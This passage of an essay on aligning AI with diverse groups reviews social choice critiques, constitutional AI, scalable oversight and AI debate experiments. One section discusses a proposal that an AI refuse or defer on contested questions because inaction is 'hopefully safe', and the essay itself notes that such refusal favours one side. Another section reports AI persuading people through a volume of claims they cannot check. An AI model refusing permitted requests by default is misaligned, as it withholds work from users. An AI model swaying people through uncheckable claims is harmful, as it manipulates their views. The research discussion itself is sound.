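The right rule may also depend on whether the question is factual. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make feedback more accurate about facts, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They also consider giving experienced evaluators more votes, which would break the democratic principle of treating all voters alike. Extra votes for pharmacologists make sense when judging whether a summary of a drug trial is accurate, but it is much harder to justify giving anyone extra votes on whether an assistant should write political essays.

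### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers are combining judgments rather than personal preferences. Evaluators asked which answer is less harmful are judging how well each one meets a standard. If most of them fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, counting their judgments equally will produce a model that repeats it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

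In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. This is good evidence about what users enjoy, but it does not settle whether a company should offer such a model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think copyright holders might deserve a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate the standards. Judging whether an answer meets an agreed standard is closer to a search for truth, because an evaluator can misapply the standard. Agreeing on the standard is still a collective decision. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. If people can't agree, each side could have its own system, as long as it does little harm to others. The abortion essay would still divide people, because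 its opponents object to anyone getting it.

This criticism is strongest against developers who add up evaluators' choices as if they were personal wants. It is weaker against Conitzer and colleagues, because the social choice theory they describe also covers approvals, grades and judgments about whether statements are true. They also consider treating ethical principles as the "voters", using each principle to rank the possible answers.

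### Public input into written principles

Companies increasingly train models on written principles as well as on evaluators' choices. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model uses a list of principles called a constitution to criticise and revise its own answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who contributes to the constitution and how to combine their contributions. Principles such as "respect the user's freedom" and "avoid harm" can also conflict, and the developer then has to decide which matters more.

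Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment with a more democratic procedure. Researchers gathered principles from the public through Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, and trained a model to follow the result. This is close to what Conitzer and colleagues recommend, because the public's votes helped determine the principles.

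OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec in the 2025 survey described earlier, then changed parts of the document that participants had disagreed with. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. But OpenAI decided which changes to make, so the survey was not a binding vote.

Anthropic's staff mainly wrote its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026. The document lists several Claude models as authors and acknowledges external reviewers, but describes itself as a statement of Anthropic's intentions for Claude. Lawfare considers it an open question whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to change it.

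## How scalable oversight researchers answer

Many scalable oversight researchers deal only with questions of fact. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes work aimed at getting language models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. A researcher with that aim can accept everything Conitzer and colleagues say about voting without changing their own work. Other researchers have written about values, and their replies range from postponing the problem to accepting most of the critics' case. Two of these replies predate both critiques, so they were not written in response to them, but they are still relevant to the critics' argument.

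### Start with one person, and wait where people disagree

Irving and Askell (2019) start with one person's values because even those are hard to learn. People asked which of two answers they prefer tend to reply quickly, and their biases and gaps in knowledge affect the reply. Irving and Askell suspect that people would answer more accurately if asked which they prefer in light of a particular argument. If so, better reasoning would also help a group, because each member's view would be better informed before anyone combined the views.

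They also doubt that developers can separate values from facts. A system that follows a rule about gender has to recognise gender, and they cite commercial classifiers that misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. Such a system would break the rule even if everybody agreed on it. Some correct answers also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Returning half may be right in one community and wrong in another. Irving and Askell suggest finding out by asking earlier players what the second player *should* return, which works if those players mostly agree.

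Irving and Askell want the AI to recognise questions on which people would still disagree after unlimited reflection. It should then choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question to further human deliberation. They think inaction is usually possible in decisions that matter for long-term safety, though a driver whose brakes have failed can't wait. They call inaction "hopefully safe" because it leaves the world as it would be without powerful AI.

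By Irving and Askell's definition, an AI can be aligned with groups whose views conflict if it finds answers that all the groups can live with. Casper and colleagues claim that it cannot. In *Hidden Consensus*, Malaysian participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, which gives some reason to think such answers are common.

But refusing or delaying also favours someone. If the assistant declines to write the abortion essay until people have deliberated, the 40% who object get what they want in the meantime. The fallback is in effect a voting rule under which the assistant refuses unless everyone accepts the answer. Unanimity is hard to get even when objections are rare. If each person independently has a 95% chance of accepting an answer, the chance that everyone accepts it is 36% in a group of 20 and less than 1% in a group of 100. A developer would have to decide how many objections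 are enough to stop the assistant, which is a question for social choice theory. Waiting makes more sense for the potentially catastrophic decisions Irving and Askell had in mind than for a chatbot's daily requests.

### People as the source of human values

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers why developers should keep human evaluators once AI systems become better at evaluating. One reason it gives is that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. Values also change, so even an AI that predicts them well would have to consult people in completely new situations.

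A commenter named Charlie disputed this online, and Sophie Bridgers replied for the authors. Bridgers conceded that "accurate" was misleading, since people can be wrong about their own values when they are rushed or badly informed. Bridgers said the claim was that humans are the source of information about human values, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions is not in line with those values. Bridgers suggested that people from different cultures could deliberate with help from AI. For example, they might discuss a series of questions, have an AI turn their answers into a draft constitution, and then criticise the draft while the AI pointed out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

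Charlie agreed about the source but thought that trying to make people more accurate was doomed. People's conclusions about values depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments, so deliberation may have no stable answer to find. Some people also regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human. Charlie wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that holds up despite inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently good AI could predict what a committee of humans would decide, which Charlie thought would make the meeting unnecessary and leave less room for manipulation.

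Bridgers's reply deals better with inconsistency than with disagreement, because its test rules out only actions that nobody would endorse. Both writing the abortion essay and refusing to write it pass, since 60% of people endorse writing it and the other 40% endorse refusing. Charlie's alternative is closer to Casper and colleagues' concern, but Charlie didn't explain how to construct such a notion of values, and even a predicted committee needs members and a way of reaching decisions.

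The paper's experiments are about facts. Evaluators checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's model Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of human evaluators was right 80.6% of the time. Using the human verdict wherever the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 89.3%, and showing those evaluators the AI's search results and quotations, without its conclusions, raised it to 91.3%. Once evaluators had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found an even smaller benefit on a wider range of tasks, where simply combining human and AI judgments beat AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

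Jain and colleagues acknowledge that moral questions may have no reliable answer key for such experiments. If people keep contributing less to fact-checking, the main reason to involve them will be that the decisions are about what they want. That makes the critics' question more pressing, because it is no reason to listen to one person rather than another.

### Deliberate first, then vote

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, accepted much of the critics' case before they made it. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), he distinguishes aligning an AI with one person from aligning it with a group, and complains that technology companies mostly decide the group questions themselves, such as what a chatbot should say when asked about abortion.

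Leike bases his proposal on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, far too much for the millions of small value judgments involved in training an AI. So Leike would record people of varied backgrounds deliberating with AI assistants that gather facts and suggest compromises. A language model would learn to imitate each participant from these recordings and a page or two about their upbringing, politics and moral views. Developers could then simulate a mini-public on any new question in minutes or hours. A ChatGPT user who objected to an answer could press a button to start one, read the whole discussion and join in.

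Someone would still have to combine the simulated citizens' views into one decision, and Leike names social choice theory as the field that studies how. The options include talking until the participants find a compromise, ordinary ranked voting and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, people can cast extra votes by spending credits, and the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes. If 40 people who care a lot spend four credits each, they get two votes apiece and outvote 60 people who care a little and spend one credit each, by 80 to 60. A developer can stop simulated voters from trading votes illicitly, as real voters might.

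Of the four replies, this one answers the social choice theorists most directly, because it includes a voting step. It resembles Conitzer and colleagues' later idea of predicting how imaginary evaluators would rate an answer. Leike warns that a bad voting rule could spoil the whole process and suggests running several rules to see whether they agree. But if they disagree, as the three rules did for the 23 voters, someone still has to choose between them.

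The most serious objection is that most people would never take part. Leike lists this as a drawback, and also that nobody would be to blame for a bad decision. Real mini-publics have a milder form of the participation problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes small deliberating groups as well informed but weak on representativeness and reach, and referendums and online consultations as having the opposite strengths. Simulation would extend the reach of deliberation, but someone who loses a simulated vote may not see why the result should bind them.

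Leike also worries that it may be hard to make simulated citizens cleverer without changing their values. Deliberators must be well educated to answer hard questions, but people's values tend to change as they become educated, so a better-informed copy of someone may no longer represent them.

### No single debater for everyone

Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with members of New York University's debate team, disagrees with people who argue that a truthful AI would solve alignment because anyone could ask it what the right thing to do was. In his October talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) accepts that people can share reasonable norms for judging truth. But he says that which arguments matter in a debate about what to do depends on the values of the person the AI serves, so "you can't have a single universal debater" for everyone.

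Irving and Askell's holiday debate shows why. In one version, the AI arguing for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, and its opponent replies that this traveller prefers heat to cold. The reply supports Bali only because of this traveller's tastes, and would be false for someone who preferred the cold. Michael makes roughly the same point about debaters that Casper and colleagues make about reward functions, and Michael's reply is the clearest concession to them of the four.

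Michael sees two further gaps, between what people say and what they want, and between what they want now and what they would want on reflection. The proposed experiment, "specification sandwiching", adapts an existing test called sandwiching. In the ordinary version, a non-expert supervises an AI using a method such as debate, and researchers check whether the result matches an expert's. For example, the non-expert might be a judge who hasn't read a short story, and the expert might be someone who has.

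Specification sandwiching starts with a person who knows only their immediate preferences and uses them to write instructions for an AI. A second AI helps the person reflect on what they really want and how to express it. The person revises the instructions, and researchers use scalable oversight to train an AI to follow them. The experiment succeeds if the person judges in hindsight that the new instructions are better than the old ones.

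A skilfully manipulated person would say the same. Michael admits this and hopes researchers can identify the conditions under which people make the mistake, then design the process to avoid them. Even if that works, the method improves one person's instructions at a time, and two people who both reflect well could disagree more than before.

### Debate in front of judges with opposed beliefs

Early debate experiments used questions with answer keys. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate consistently beat advice from a single AI but had mixed results against a judge answering alone.

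Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, kept the answer key but chose judges who disagreed. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to assess 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In the other half, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The judges' accuracy changed as follows:

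| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups became about seven points more accurate after a debate, though for the sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was small enough to be chance. The result supports Irving and Askell's view that better reasoning helps people who start from opposed beliefs. But one of the claims was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones, which is a much more factual question than whether a government should make masks compulsory. Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about climate change, though only with AI judges. Debate does not always help with factual questions either. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, it made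 evaluators less likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five AI models on questions that people disagree about and that had no set correct answers, such as whether doctors should take bone marrow from one patient to save four others from paralysis, if doing so would paralyse the donor. The models often gave neutral answers when asked directly, but tended to take a side when they acted as debaters or judges, even though a tie was allowed. AI judges also tended to keep their initial view, whichever models were debating.

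This is a warning for anyone who wants AI to replace human judges in debates about values, as Leike's simulated citizens would partly do. A developer might mistake the verdict for the outcome of a fair contest when it mostly reflects the judge's starting view. The study had no human judges, though, and some of its questions, such as whether parallel universes exist, probably have correct answers that nobody knows.

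Irving and Askell suggest a way to test debate on value-laden questions when researchers know only part of the right answer. In one experiment, employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Researchers don't know which applicants an employer should call back, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. Researchers could therefore measure whether debate reduces the name's effect.

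### Informing people or changing their minds

Deliberation with AI help could also move people's opinions without informing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than did a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions. Of those who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

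The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. So the participants were not simply learning facts and updating their views. But this doesn't show that their values changed, since support for a policy depends on both factual beliefs and values.

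Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. Michael argues that an opposing debater will expose manipulation. The COVID-19 experiment offers some support, because a single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate while a debate made them more accurate. But an opponent may help less on a question of values, where an appeal can be one-sided without containing a false statement to expose.

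Most of the persuasion also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel that voted right after such a conversation would record opinions that many members would soon lose. Organisers could ask members again some months later and give less weight to a result that had reversed.

### Debate for each panel member, then a vote

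The two research programmes could be combined, with debate informing each member of a panel and a voting rule settling the remaining disagreements. Leike's proposal comes closest, with AI-assisted deliberation followed by a vote. Using debates as the assistance, and real panel members for at least the important questions, is an inference from these sources and has not been tested.

The earlier example of 23 voters shows what such a design could achieve. Answer C won under the Borda count, A under instant runoff and B under ranked pairs. Suppose the two voters who ranked the answers C, B, A learn from a debate that C contains a factual error, and change their ranking to B, C, A. The Borda count now gives B 26 points, C 23 and A 20, so B wins under both the Borda count and ranked pairs. Instant runoff still eliminates C and elects A by 12 votes to 11. The debate has corrected a mistake, but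 the result still depends on the voting rule. The panel should choose a rule before the debates, because afterwards members could favour whichever one helps their side.

Michael's point about debaters also affects the design, because members with different values need different arguments, so each would need debates suited to them. Separate debates would also make it less likely that one misleading argument fools the whole panel, which matters because Condorcet's theorem assumes that members err independently. But members would no longer have heard the same case, and those who lost the vote might suspect that the AI had steered the others, though publishing the transcripts would let them check.

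Someone would also have to decide which questions to debate as matters of fact and which to vote on. One of the imagined evaluators of the abortion essay dislikes machines writing political persuasion for anyone who asks. How strongly AI-written arguments sway readers is a factual question, and a debater could present Hackenburg and colleagues' results to the whole panel as evidence. Some of the 60% who want the assistant to write the essay might then change their minds. Others would reply that adults are entitled to read persuasive essays, however effective they are, and the panel would have to vote on that.
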